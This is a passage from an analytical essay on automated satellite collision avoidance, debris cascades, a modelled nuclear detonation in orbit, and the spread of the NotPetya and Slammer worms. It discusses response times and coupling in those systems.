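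Outside such agreements, SpaceX says other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the half-year, so Starlink nearly always gives way. This simple rule works only if the software has accurate information about where the other satellite is going.

### The close pass of December 2025

On 10 December 2025, a Kinetica 1 rocket operated by the Chinese company CAS Space put nine satellites into orbit. Two days later, one of them passed about 200 metres from STARLINK-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometres.

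Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, wrote that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. CAS Space replied that it always chooses launch times that avoid known objects. The company added that the pass, if it happened, came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, long after the launch mission had ended. Wall (2025) quotes both statements in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*.

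The two accounts are compatible. Screening for a launch ends soon afterwards, and regular screening begins only when the new satellites enter the catalogue, a gap that SpaceX says can last from one day to several weeks. SpaceX reduces the risk from its own launches by releasing satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, and uploading their ephemerides within hours. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites, called CAS Space's reply "reasonable" (Thubron, 2025, *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*). But the reply leaves open who should have shared the satellite's path after the rocket company's work was done.

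Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later claimed that the first orbital data for the satellite dated from just under 14 minutes before the pass. The South China Morning Post reported the claim from a Chinese article, and The EurAsian Times' *China Threat Pushes Starlink Down?* (2026) relayed that report. The EurAsian Times describes the data as "generated" 14 minutes beforehand, whereas SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China* (2026) describes them as "created and shared" by then. The difference matters because SpaceX could not use the data until it received them.

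McDowell's account in Jonathan's Space Report (2025) supports the general point. He puts the pass at about 03:30 UTC on 12 December, 47 and a half hours after launch, and writes that US tracking data arrived too late for an avoidance burn. SpaceX also lists three failures to reduce risk involving satellites from this launch, and blames the screening gap for all of them. The claim is therefore plausible, but the figure of 14 minutes comes from only one group of researchers. They identify the other satellite as a Chinese imaging satellite, while McDowell suggests it may have been one from the United Arab Emirates.

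### Satellites that move without notice

In August 2026, another satellite manoeuvred unannounced, and STARLINK-2140 received an updated warning only half an hour before the two were due to pass. This was also too late to use its thrusters, so it turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible target. The satellites passed 134 metres apart, according to SpaceX's account in Tesla Mag.

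In an earlier case, there was more time to react. On 1 October 2025, STARLINK-32710 was due to pass about 9 kilometres from another satellite. The other satellite manoeuvred four and a half hours before the pass, which cut the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX detected the change in less than an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to pass 1 kilometre away.

Most of the difference comes from the time available for correction, because Starlink's electric thrusters produce very little thrust. Ignoring the curvature of the orbit, the distance a constant push moves a satellite grows with the square of the time, so half an hour of thrust would move it only about a fiftieth as far as three and a half hours. An earlier warning would have made a difference in August, but a faster computer or controller would have made almost none.

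Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 approaches that occurred less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre by the other satellite. Most of these approaches probably posed little danger, but if a manoeuvre had created a risk, Starlink would have lacked the information to avoid the other satellite. In 2026, Starlink satellites encountered about 650 of other operators' manoeuvring satellites, and ephemerides were shared for only about half of them. Some operators withhold ephemerides to protect commercial information, and others cannot get permission from their governments to share them.

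Judging by Nicolls's figures, the problem largely concerns Chinese and Russian satellites, although UA.News reports that some American, European and Japanese operators don't share their satellites' planned paths either. Military operators have a reason for secrecy, because a rival that knows a spy satellite's future path can hide things before it arrives. The US catalogue may also leave out some objects for national security reasons. SpaceX therefore monitors other satellites itself with a system called Stargaze, which uses the navigation cameras on Starlink satellites. Nicolls estimates that Stargaze tracks about 90% of the manoeuvring satellites that cross Starlink's orbits. However, it detects manoeuvres only after they begin, which is much less useful than knowing about them beforehand.

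### When two satellites avoid each other

SpaceX's first well-known encounter with another operator involved a communication failure. In September 2019, when SpaceX had launched only 60 Starlink satellites, the European Space Agency (ESA) had to move its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid one of them. SpaceX said a communication bug had kept it from learning of the collision risk in advance, according to the Brazilian report *Rede de sátelites de Elon Musk causa transtorno na órbita terrestre*, published by Veja. ESA could resolve the close approach alone because the Starlink satellite stayed on its predicted path.

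If both satellites move to avoid a collision, their moves can cancel out, as can happen when a submarine and a UUV both go up or both go down. Two automatic systems could do this after the same warning if neither had received the other's new path.

In March 2021, the US Space Force warned OneWeb, another satellite internet company, of a 1.3% chance that one of its newly launched satellites would hit a Starlink satellite. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, said SpaceX disabled its automatic system while the companies coordinated, then steered its satellite away manually. He complained that an operator without such a system "won't understand what yours is trying to do". SpaceX did not comment for The Verge's *OneWeb, SpaceX satellites dodged a potential collision in orbit*.

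Turning the system off works for a single encounter, but not for more than a thousand manoeuvres a day. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, describes how one fleet's manoeuvre could invalidate another's forecast, prompt a second manoeuvre and create new conjunctions. This is interactive complexity in Perrow's sense, since each system could follow its rules and still disrupt the other. Oktenli does not think a cascade is inevitable. SpaceX now runs a free coordination service, which it says calculates conjunction risks in under a minute, so the danger depends largely on whether other operators use it.

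### Approaches that take days

Some satellites approach others on purpose, and much more slowly. In October 2026, the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar-imaging satellite that the Ukrainian military has reportedly used. In *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, Buitrago Montenegro (2026) reconstructed the approach from public orbital data and found that the Russian satellite must have manoeuvred to make it.

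Cosmos 2612 had moved into almost the same orbital plane as its target in May. On 30 September it climbed about 47 kilometres, which let it drift relative to the target, and it came back down between 10 and 12 October. On 18 October the two satellites passed within 790 metres of each other, and perhaps much closer, at a relative speed of about 8 centimetres a second. They stayed within 5 kilometres of each other for 41 hours, whereas two satellites that cross at right angles are that close for about one second.

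In low orbit, satellites must deliberately match orbits to make such approaches. In geostationary orbit, slow relative motion is normal, because neighbouring satellites travel in the same direction at almost the same speed. An inspection satellite flying 10 kilometres above its target drifts about 94 kilometres a day relative to it, so it would need more than ten days to close a distance of 1,000 kilometres. The target's operators can watch it coming, ask its owner what it is doing and move away if necessary. Satellites can also stay close together for long periods. Two Chinese satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, stayed within 1 kilometre of each other for about 16 days after separating at the end of a refuelling experiment, according to Jonathan's Space Report.

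There can still be little time to respond at the end of an approach. A satellite 1 kilometre away that speeds up by 1 metre a second towards its target arrives in about 17 minutes. A collision threshold is little help in judging whether it will do so, because that depends on its owner's intentions. Buitrago Montenegro could not establish the purpose of the Cosmos 2612 approach, or whether ICEYE had agreed to it.

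### Should a probability authorise a manoeuvre?

Oktenli argues that a collision probability above a threshold should not be enough by itself to permit a machine to move. The probability is an estimate that depends on the data and the model, and two conjunctions with the same probability may call for different actions. One might involve old data, a crewed spacecraft or a satellite that can also manoeuvre. At ESA, several teams start preparing a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, but people still decide whether to carry it out.

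A dispute over China's space station shows how far estimates of collision risk can differ. The station moved twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied that neither approach had met its emergency criteria, according to The Space Review. A Chinese analysis, *中国空间站与Starlink卫星的接近事件分析*, concluded that the manoeuvres were necessary because errors in position were hard to assess and the probability of a collision could have reached 1 in 100,000.

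Oktenli would allow software to make small, reversible corrections within set limits, and require stronger evidence or human approval for larger ones. He does not want people to approve every manoeuvre, since the delay could itself be dangerous. The workload would also be considerable, because operators typically receive about two alerts per satellite per week that need manual assessment. For 10,000 satellites, that would keep about 20 analysts busy around the clock, even if each alert took only ten minutes.

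Scharre's case for requiring a person to approve each attack is much stronger than the case for requiring one to approve each orbital correction. A mistaken attack can kill people, while an unnecessary manoeuvre usually wastes only a little fuel, which favours automatic action and a low threshold for moving. But Sgobba points out that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts", and the fuel they use shortens their working lives. SpaceX's caution also burdens other operators, because each unnecessary move changes their forecasts.

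The hardest part of Oktenli's proposal is that a machine should have less authority when its data are old or unreliable. The software could still take the safest action already authorised for such conditions, and STARLINK-2140 did something similar when it turned edge-on. However, poor data accounted for most of the failures SpaceX reported, and a satellite that does not manoeuvre because its forecast is uncertain may collide with another object.

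## Satellite destruction and chains of debris collisions

When two satellites collide at orbital speed, they can break into thousands of fragments, any of which may later hit something else. In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA argued that each collision adds fragments that make further collisions more likely, so a belt of debris could grow around the Earth. They predicted that random collisions would become an important source of small debris from about 2000. After that, the debris would increase exponentially even if as many objects left orbit as entered it. John Gabbard, of the North American air defence command NORAD, called this process the Kessler syndrome.

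In a chain of debris collisions, gravity and air drag determine the fragments' paths, not decisions made by machines. Satellites and their operators can only try to avoid the fragments.

### How one collision leads to more

If N objects move at random through a volume V, they collide at roughly this rate:

**collisions per second = N² × A × v ÷ 2V**

Here A is the area within which two objects touch and v is their relative speed. Suppose 3,600 satellites share a shell 30 kilometres thick at an altitude of 550 kilometres, with a collision area of 300 square metres and a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second. This is close to Starlink's busiest shell in 2025. If none manoeuvred, two would collide about every 11 days. With twice as many satellites, a collision would occur every 2.7 days.

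*The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) points out that sources of debris other than collisions grow only in proportion to the number of objects. As orbits fill up, collisions must therefore eventually become the main source.

A small fragment can continue the chain. At 10 kilometres a second, it can break up a satellite 1,250 times its mass, so a 600-gram fragment can destroy a 750-kilogram satellite. Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025), estimated how many fragments of that relative size came from each of six satellites that broke up in orbit or in ground tests. The median was 112 fragments per satellite.

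Air drag works against this growth by pulling fragments down until they burn up. A simplified equation for the number of these dangerous fragments, F, shows how the two effects compete:

**yearly change in F = S + (k × p × F) − (F ÷ T)**

S is the number of satellite breakups each year from causes other than fragment strikes, such as collisions between whole satellites. k is the number of dangerous fragments each breakup produces, about 100. p is the yearly chance that a given fragment breaks up a satellite, which rises with the number of satellites. T is the number of years a fragment typically stays in orbit.

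The fragments multiply without limit if k × p × T is greater than 1. If k is 100, this happens when a fragment has more than a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a satellite before falling out of orbit.

Altitude matters because the air thins quickly with height, which makes T much longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 1 in 1,000. If fragments last 5 years, their number levels off at twice what the other causes alone would sustain. If they last 50 years, their number keeps growing, though it takes about nine years to double.

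Lewis and Kessler compared the satellites and rocket stages in orbit in March 2025 with two thresholds. Above the "unstable" threshold, the number of fragments grows but eventually levels off, while above the "runaway" threshold it grows without limit. The population exceeded the unstable threshold at every altitude between 400 and 1,000 kilometres, and the runaway threshold at nearly every altitude between 520 and 1,000. In 1999, the runaway region below 1,000 kilometres extended only from 800 to 970. Lewis and Kessler assumed that operators keep the number of intact objects constant indefinitely, so the thresholds indicate the eventual outcome but not how soon it would occur.

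### What earlier breakups left in orbit

| Event | Altitude | Catalogued fragments | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-satellite test, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | All gone within about 15 years |
| Chinese anti-satellite test, 2007 | 860 km | 3,536 | Decades or centuries for many |
| Iridium-Cosmos collision, 2009 | 780 km | 2,375 | Decades or centuries for many |
| Russian anti-satellite test, 2021 | 485 km | More than 1,500, by an early US count | Probably years, judging by the 1985 test |

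In January 2007, a Chinese interceptor hit Fengyun-1C, a disused Chinese weather satellite, at about 9 kilometres a second. The test produced more catalogued fragments than the accident two years later, although the two satellites in the accident together had more than twice Fengyun-1C's mass. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* describes the debris from such tests as outsized compared with that from accidents. In this case, the difference may be partly because the accident was only a partial hit. Lewis and Kessler found unusually few large fragments from the Iridium satellite and suggest that some of it may have escaped the impact.

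In that accident, on 10 February 2009, the working communications satellite Iridium 33 hit the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 above Siberia. It was the first collision in orbit between two intact objects. Kessler and colleagues list three earlier accidental collisions between catalogued objects, which together added only seven fragments to the catalogue. *An Orbital House of Cards* attributes the 2009 collision mainly to poor sharing of manoeuvre plans between operators. Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre, so any plan that was not shared must have been for Iridium 33.

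On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct satellite of 1,750 kilograms. The International Space Station, which orbits somewhat lower, passed through or near the debris about every 90 minutes. The seven people on board, two of them Russian cosmonauts, closed the hatches to several modules and sheltered in the docked spacecraft that could have returned them to Earth. The station can move to avoid a tracked object, but trackers need time to catalogue a new cloud of fragments. Sheltering was therefore the only quick way to protect the crew, and it left the station itself exposed.

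The Russian and Chinese governments each chose to create debris, and nobody could retrieve the fragments once the interceptors struck. The target's altitude largely determined how long the fragments would remain a hazard to other operators.

### How soon a collision would follow if avoidance stopped

Most working satellites can dodge tracked objects, but the collision formula does not account for this. The CRASH Clock measures how much satellites rely on manoeuvring to avoid collisions. It is the expected time until two catalogued objects collide if all manoeuvres stop.

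In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Sarah Thiele, Aaron Boley and colleagues divide low orbit into thin shells and count the satellites, rocket stages and debris in each. They apply the collision formula to every pairing of these types, add up the rates and take the inverse to get the expected time between collisions. The formula assumes that objects are spread at random within each shell, but real constellations follow orderly patterns, so they also simulated the actual orbits for a month. In the simulation, two objects passed within 1 kilometre of each other every 44 seconds on average, compared with every 36 seconds by the formula.

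The clock stood at 164 days in January 2018 and 5.5 days in June 2025. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one collision within t days is:

**chance = 1 − e^(−t ÷ clock)**

| Date | Clock | Chance within 24 hours | Chance within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% | 4% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% | 72% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% | 94% |

The first version of the paper gave much shorter times, 2.8 days for June 2025 and 121 days for 2018. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026), a web page that tracks the value, says only that the team revised the paper after "community feedback". The original equation for collisions between satellites counted each pair twice because it lacked a factor of one half. In the revised version, the time between close approaches in Starlink's densest shell doubled from 11 minutes to 22, so double counting probably explains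 most of the change.

The result also depends on what counts as a collision. The standard clock counts any two satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other, and any satellite and piece of debris that pass within 5 metres, though some of these would miss. Thiele and colleagues acknowledge that these distances indicate possible collisions, while distances of 4.8 and 2.4 metres indicate probable ones. With the smaller distances, the clock lengthens to 23 days for 2025 and 701 days for 2018, and the chance of a collision within 24 hours in June 2025 is about 4% rather than 17%. The choice of distances changes the 2025 value by a factor of four, but the clock shortened about thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025 under either definition.

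Satellites are unlikely to all stop manoeuvring at once, but a solar storm could have nearly the same effect. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, mostly to counter the extra drag. These manoeuvres and the unpredictable drag made collisions very difficult to forecast. The Carrington storm of 1859 was at least twice as intense. If a storm or software fault stopped all avoidance for 12 hours, the chance of a collision would be about 18% at the May 2026 value.

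The clock covers only the time to the first collision, although some readers took it for a countdown to the Kessler syndrome. Thiele told The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days* that her team made no claim about a runaway chain of collisions. In their paper, they compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and write that satellites would keep working afterward, but at a higher risk. The clock also leaves out debris too small to track, which Boley considers the biggest risk in orbit because it can disable a satellite without warning. A disabled satellite can no longer move to avoid collisions.

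### A nuclear detonation in low orbit

A nuclear weapon could stop satellites from avoiding collisions across almost all of low orbit. In 2024, the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, but vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the ban on doing so. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models what such a weapon could do to about 13,300 satellites in orbit in January 2026.

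Their main case is a one-megaton detonation 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. X-rays disable 383 satellites immediately, or 2.9% of the total. Most of the damage comes later, from electrons emitted by the bomb's radioactive debris. The Earth's magnetic field traps about half of these electrons in a belt, and satellites absorb a further dose each time they pass through it. In 1962, a belt created by the United States' Starfish Prime test damaged satellites already in orbit and others launched later.

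In the model, 25% of the satellites fail within one day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. This is a very large common-mode failure, because satellites with different owners and designs all pass through the same belt.

The calculation assumes that each satellite has shielding equivalent to 2 millimetres of aluminium and fails after absorbing a radiation dose of 40 krad. The team also tested smaller bombs and a tolerance of 120 krad. The table gives the time until 90% of satellites have failed.

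| Explosive yield | Tolerance of 40 krad | Tolerance of 120 krad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 4 days | 10 days |
| 100 kilotons | 33 days | 93 days |
| 10 kilotons | 320 days | More than a year |

Tougher satellites would therefore last only a few days longer after the largest bomb, but most could survive a year after the smallest. The model uses 40 krad for all satellites, a rough average of 10 krad for civilian satellites and 300 krad for military ones. If those two values are right, most civilian satellites would fail sooner than the model predicts and many military ones later.

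The location of the burst matters as much as its size. The same bomb would not create a lasting belt if it exploded near the magnetic equator above parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia, because the electrons would drift into the atmosphere over the South Atlantic, where the magnetic field is weak. Petersen and colleagues chose a location that produces one of the most intense belts, so their result is close to the worst case for a bomb of that size. An attacker could choose the same location, however.

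A failed satellite stays in orbit but can no longer avoid others. The model assumes that avoidance prevents 99% of collisions if at least one of the two objects still works. Immediately after the burst, the expected wait for a collision is about 250 days. Within two weeks it falls to about 4 days, the same as if every satellite had lost the ability to manoeuvre at the outset. The chance of at least one collision within 15 days is 95%.

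The model gives about 6 collisions in the first month and 19 in the first year, compared with about one in the first year without a detonation. The rate then drops, and the total over the decade is 26, compared with 12 without a detonation. From the third year, collisions are less frequent than they would have been without the detonation, because drag has removed so many of the dead satellites, but the services those satellites provided are still lost.

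Operators would have some warning of the collisions but could do little to prevent them. Half the satellites fail within 1.9 days, probably too soon for electric thrusters to bring many of them down first.

These collision counts are much less certain than the satellite failures. The estimate ranges from 16 to 88 collisions over the decade, depending on the assumed size of the objects. If the upper atmosphere stayed as thin as it is when the Sun is least active, the estimate would rise to 477, but Petersen and colleagues present this as an illustration of weak drag, not a forecast. Their model leaves out new launches and debris smaller than 10 centimetres, and averages over each altitude instead of following individual orbits. Without a detonation, it predicts slightly more than one collision a year, which a few years of observation could test.

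### How slowly a cascade would grow

Kessler himself thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger. He and his colleagues criticise an episode of the Japanese animated series *Planetes* in which a cascade quickly produces billions of fragments and cuts the Earth off from space. At the densities of 2010, they expected collisions to take decades to change the small-debris environment significantly, and much longer to produce anything like the scene in the series. They added that a rapid, ill-planned expansion in low orbit could speed this up. The number of active satellites has since grown more than tenfold, so their estimate may now be too optimistic.

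The detonation study also gives some support to the sceptics. Even with nearly every satellite dead, only about 5 of the 26 collisions over the decade involve a satellite and debris, while 19 involve two satellites. The early surge therefore comes mainly from satellites that cannot steer, not from fragments of earlier collisions. But the study stops after ten years, and Petersen and colleagues think that slow growth in debris could still become runaway growth over a century or so.

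Using lower orbits is the most practical way to reduce the risk. According to TechSpot's *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*, drag gradually clears debris below about 600 kilometres, but debris above that height can last for decades or centuries. In January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 kilometres to about 480 during the year. That would take them below the region that Lewis and Kessler found to exceed the runaway threshold, but they would still be in the unstable region.

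Lower orbits shorten the life of debris but do not necessarily make a first collision less likely. The same number of satellites in a thinner or more crowded shell would collide sooner if operators lost control of them. The CRASH Clock fell from 3.8 days in late January 2026 to 2.5 days in early May, as operators continued to launch satellites.

### Slow, but impossible to undo

A cascade seems loosely coupled if judged only by time, because governments and companies have decades to respond. Kessler and colleagues recommend that operators stop leaving dead satellites and rocket stages in orbit, and expect that someone will also have to bring down some of those already there. Either step would lower p in the fragment equation by leaving fewer objects to hit. If collision avoidance failed across all of low orbit, however, the first collision could happen within days.

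However, the intervention window also depends on how long correction takes. Nobody has a practical way to collect thousands of small fragments on different orbits, so after a breakup at 860 kilometres the only correction is drag, which may take centuries. If one of those fragments is going to hit a satellite in 30 years, the window for removing it is already negative, and in this sense even a slow process can be tightly coupled.

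Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious but does not always make the next one harder to prevent. A working satellite can still dodge a tracked fragment, and an operator can move to a cleaner altitude, so later collisions remain partly avoidable. Irreversibility tightens the coupling most where dead satellites and rocket stages share a high orbit with long-lived debris, because these objects cannot manoeuvre. At 480 kilometres, drag provides a buffer by clearing debris even if every satellite and control centre has failed, but operators have to choose that altitude before an accident.

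## NotPetya, a cyber weapon that spread beyond its target

On 27 June 2017, a worm called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Worms can multiply the way orbital debris does, but far faster. NotPetya infected thousands of machines in under two minutes.

In February 2018, the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were also hit (Fortune, 2018). In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's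 *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* states that the charges are only accusations.

### Release through a software update

According to the indictment published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the attackers released NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies doing business in Ukraine use to send tax information to the government. The program regularly checks a server for updates. The attackers allegedly altered the update files in April, May and June, and the April version also collected the tax identification number of each organisation that installed it. On 27 June, from about 12:14 to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, they allegedly redirected update requests to their own server in France, which sent out NotPetya.

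From there NotPetya spread automatically. It stole login details from one computer to get into others, and it exploited flaws in Windows that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier, according to the HIPAA Journal. It could still use stolen login details to get into a fully patched computer. It then encrypted the computer's files, restarted the computer and demanded $300. The demand was a ruse, because the attackers could not restore the files of anyone who paid.

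### Merck, Maersk and a hospital group in Pennsylvania

The American drug company Merck received the update through a server in its Ukrainian office. The malware infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* attributes the 90-second figure to Merck. The attack halted production for a time, which was one reason Merck had to borrow doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from a US government stockpile.

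At the Danish shipping company Maersk, the first sign of NotPetya was laptops restarting here and there. Lewis Woodcock, who headed cybersecurity compliance, said the problem did not look like a cyberattack at first (Palmer, 2019, *The key lesson Maersk learned from battling the NotPetya attack*). Adam Banks, the company's technology chief, said NotPetya infected 55,000 user computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. The server totals of 7,000 and 6,200 do not agree, so these numbers are approximate. The attack disrupted 17 port terminals, including ones in Rotterdam and Los Angeles.

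NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, a group of two hospitals and dozens of clinics in Pennsylvania, at 2:23 p.m. Moscow time. That was just over two hours after the release began and more than an hour before the attackers stopped sending the update. Doctors lost access to patient histories and laboratory results, and staff had to repeat tests before operations. The most important systems were down for about a week.

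| Organisation | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Merck | $1.4 billion (insurance claim) |
| TNT Express, a FedEx subsidiary | About $400 million |
| Maersk | $200–300 million |
| Nuance, a US software company | $53 million in one quarter |
| Heritage Valley | More than $2 million |

These figures measure different things. The indictment says that a large US drug manufacturer, presumably Merck, spent more than $500 million on its response, well below the insurance claim. The Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) takes its range from Maersk's interim results.

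Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* puts the worldwide damage at around $10 billion. Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both were right, all other countries together would have lost $2 billion, but the five organisations in the table alone account for slightly more than that. ESET's figure may therefore be a better estimate of Ukraine's share of infected computers than of its share of the financial losses.

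### Why nobody could predict its path

The attackers could look up which organisations had installed their altered update, so they had a good idea of where NotPetya would start, but they had no comparable list of the networks connected to those organisations.

Heritage Valley could not have been expected to foresee a link to Ukrainian tax software when it signed a contract for dictation services with Dictaphone in 2003. Nuance bought Dictaphone three years later, and according to Heritage Valley's lawsuit, NotPetya came in through a trusted private connection with Nuance (Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*). A judge dismissed the suit, but the indictment also says that the infection came from another organisation's network.

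NotPetya's spread is a clear example of interactive complexity. The update server, the shared passwords and the private connections all worked as intended, but together they formed a route that no one had mapped.

NotPetya also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Russia cited such infections as evidence of its innocence, but they are equally consistent with a weapon that its owners could not control. It is unknown whether the attackers wanted to confine the damage to Ukraine or did not care.

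### Slammer had already outrun people in 2003

Fast worms existed before NotPetya. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began to infect computers running Microsoft database software, six months after Microsoft had issued a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Infections from an earlier worm, Code Red, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

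Slammer spread fast because it was small enough to fit into a single packet of data, so an infected computer could send out copies without waiting for a reply. If it had kept spreading at its initial rate, one copy would have become 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Its growth slowed because the copies soon clogged the networks they were using.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the earliest filters were in place. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, and the traffic was unusually easy to block. The paper concluded that only automatic defences could limit the spread of such a worm. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

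If NotPetya started from one machine at Merck, its spread to 10,000 machines in 90 seconds implies a doubling time of about 7 seconds, slightly shorter than Slammer's. The comparison is rough because a company's internal network is much smaller than the internet and its computers trust one another more.

### Minutes were too long for the victims

Messages cross a company network in a fraction of a second, and staff are normally in contact with their own machines. The intervention window therefore depends almost entirely on how long detection, decision and correction take. For the time to effect, the table uses the five minutes NotPetya took to reach 20,000 machines at Merck, about half the eventual total. At Maersk, switching off every computer took more than two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* with Banks. The other response times are assumptions.

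| Response | Detection | Decision | Correction | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff switch off every computer | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 120 minutes | −123 minutes |
| Staff isolate every site with one command | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | −4 minutes |
| Software isolates the first site by itself | 20 seconds | None | 10 seconds | 4.5 minutes |

Even staff who notice the trouble within three minutes, which is very fast, act too late. If infections double steadily, software that responded within 30 seconds would face only about 20 infected machines. But it might cut off a healthy factory by mistake, which is a general problem with automatic cyber defence.

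The window for responding seems longer if it ends when files are destroyed. NotPetya tried to spread before it encrypted anything, so an infected computer kept its files for a while. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of information security, said most of the damage was done within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. A company that could switch off all its computers nine minutes after the first infection would have had 51 minutes to spare. Maersk's two-hour shutdown came too late for most of its machines but may have saved some.

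Heritage Valley was first infected two hours after the release began, which was ample time to close one connection to a supplier. But it had no warning that an attack on Ukraine was spreading to Pennsylvania. Most of the harm there came from the hidden connection, rather than from tight coupling as at Merck.

### The copy that survived a power cut

Maersk had backups of much of its data, and its mainframes and Linux computers were not infected. But the index to the backups was on an infected server, and the company had lost its Active Directory, the database that identifies users on a Windows network and controls what they may do. About 150 servers held copies of the directory, and each could replace another that failed. NotPetya disabled them together because they all ran the same software on the same network. The backup generators at Fukushima had failed together for a similar reason.

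One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* gives the popular account that the server was in Ghana. Powell and Banks, both senior Maersk officials, place it in Lagos, Nigeria, and are probably the better authority. Banks said the power cut lasted 48 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

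Staff removed the server and flew it to Copenhagen, reportedly in a first-class seat. Recovering the directory still took nine days, and Powell said that "isn't good enough" (Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*). Banks estimates that the Lagos copy saved up to four weeks.

Nobody planned the power cut, and nobody in Copenhagen could have arranged it once the attack began, so it was neither a designed buffer nor an improvised one. It also reverses the usual effect of a contact gap, because the Lagos server was safe only while nothing could reach it. An offline backup provides the same protection deliberately, and Powell now considers one "absolutely critical", according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

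In the meantime, Maersk's employees organised shipments with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. The company reopened its key applications after five days (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*). The computer network was tightly coupled, but the shipping business around it had enough slack for employees to keep some cargo moving with manual workarounds.

### Why the attackers could not call it back

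The attackers stopped sending out NotPetya after about three and a quarter hours, but they may have had no way to recall the copies already released. The indictment describes a way of sending commands to computers that had installed the altered M.E.Doc update, but none for the copies that spread from those computers to others. Such a channel may still have existed, since an indictment is not a full technical analysis. If it did not, the contact gap for those copies was endless and the attackers' intervention window was negative for every later victim.

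If the attackers had learned of the hospital infection the moment it happened, they could have shut down the French server at 2:23 p.m. and spared anyone who had not yet requested the update. But this would not have helped Heritage Valley, where copies were already spreading by themselves, and the attackers could not have decrypted the files afterwards.

Attackers also have reasons not to build in a recall command. Defenders who discovered the command could use it to disable the weapon, and investigators might trace the channel used to send it back to the attackers.

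Developers can build limits into a worm even if it has no recall command. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers, spreading well beyond its target, the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It checked each computer for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motor drives, and did no physical damage where it did not find one. Its developers, widely believed to be American and Israeli, also set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading. Like NotPetya's developers, they could not predict where their worm would spread, but they had restricted what it would do on the computers it infected. This required detailed knowledge of one plant, which an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country's businesses does not have and may not want.

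### Was NotPetya autonomous?

One can reasonably object that NotPetya was merely self-copying code. It followed the same fixed steps on every computer, searching for other computers on the network, copying itself to them, encrypting files and restarting the machine. It did not learn, weigh alternatives or understand that one of its victims was a hospital. Slammer was simpler still, picking its targets at random with a flawed random number generator.

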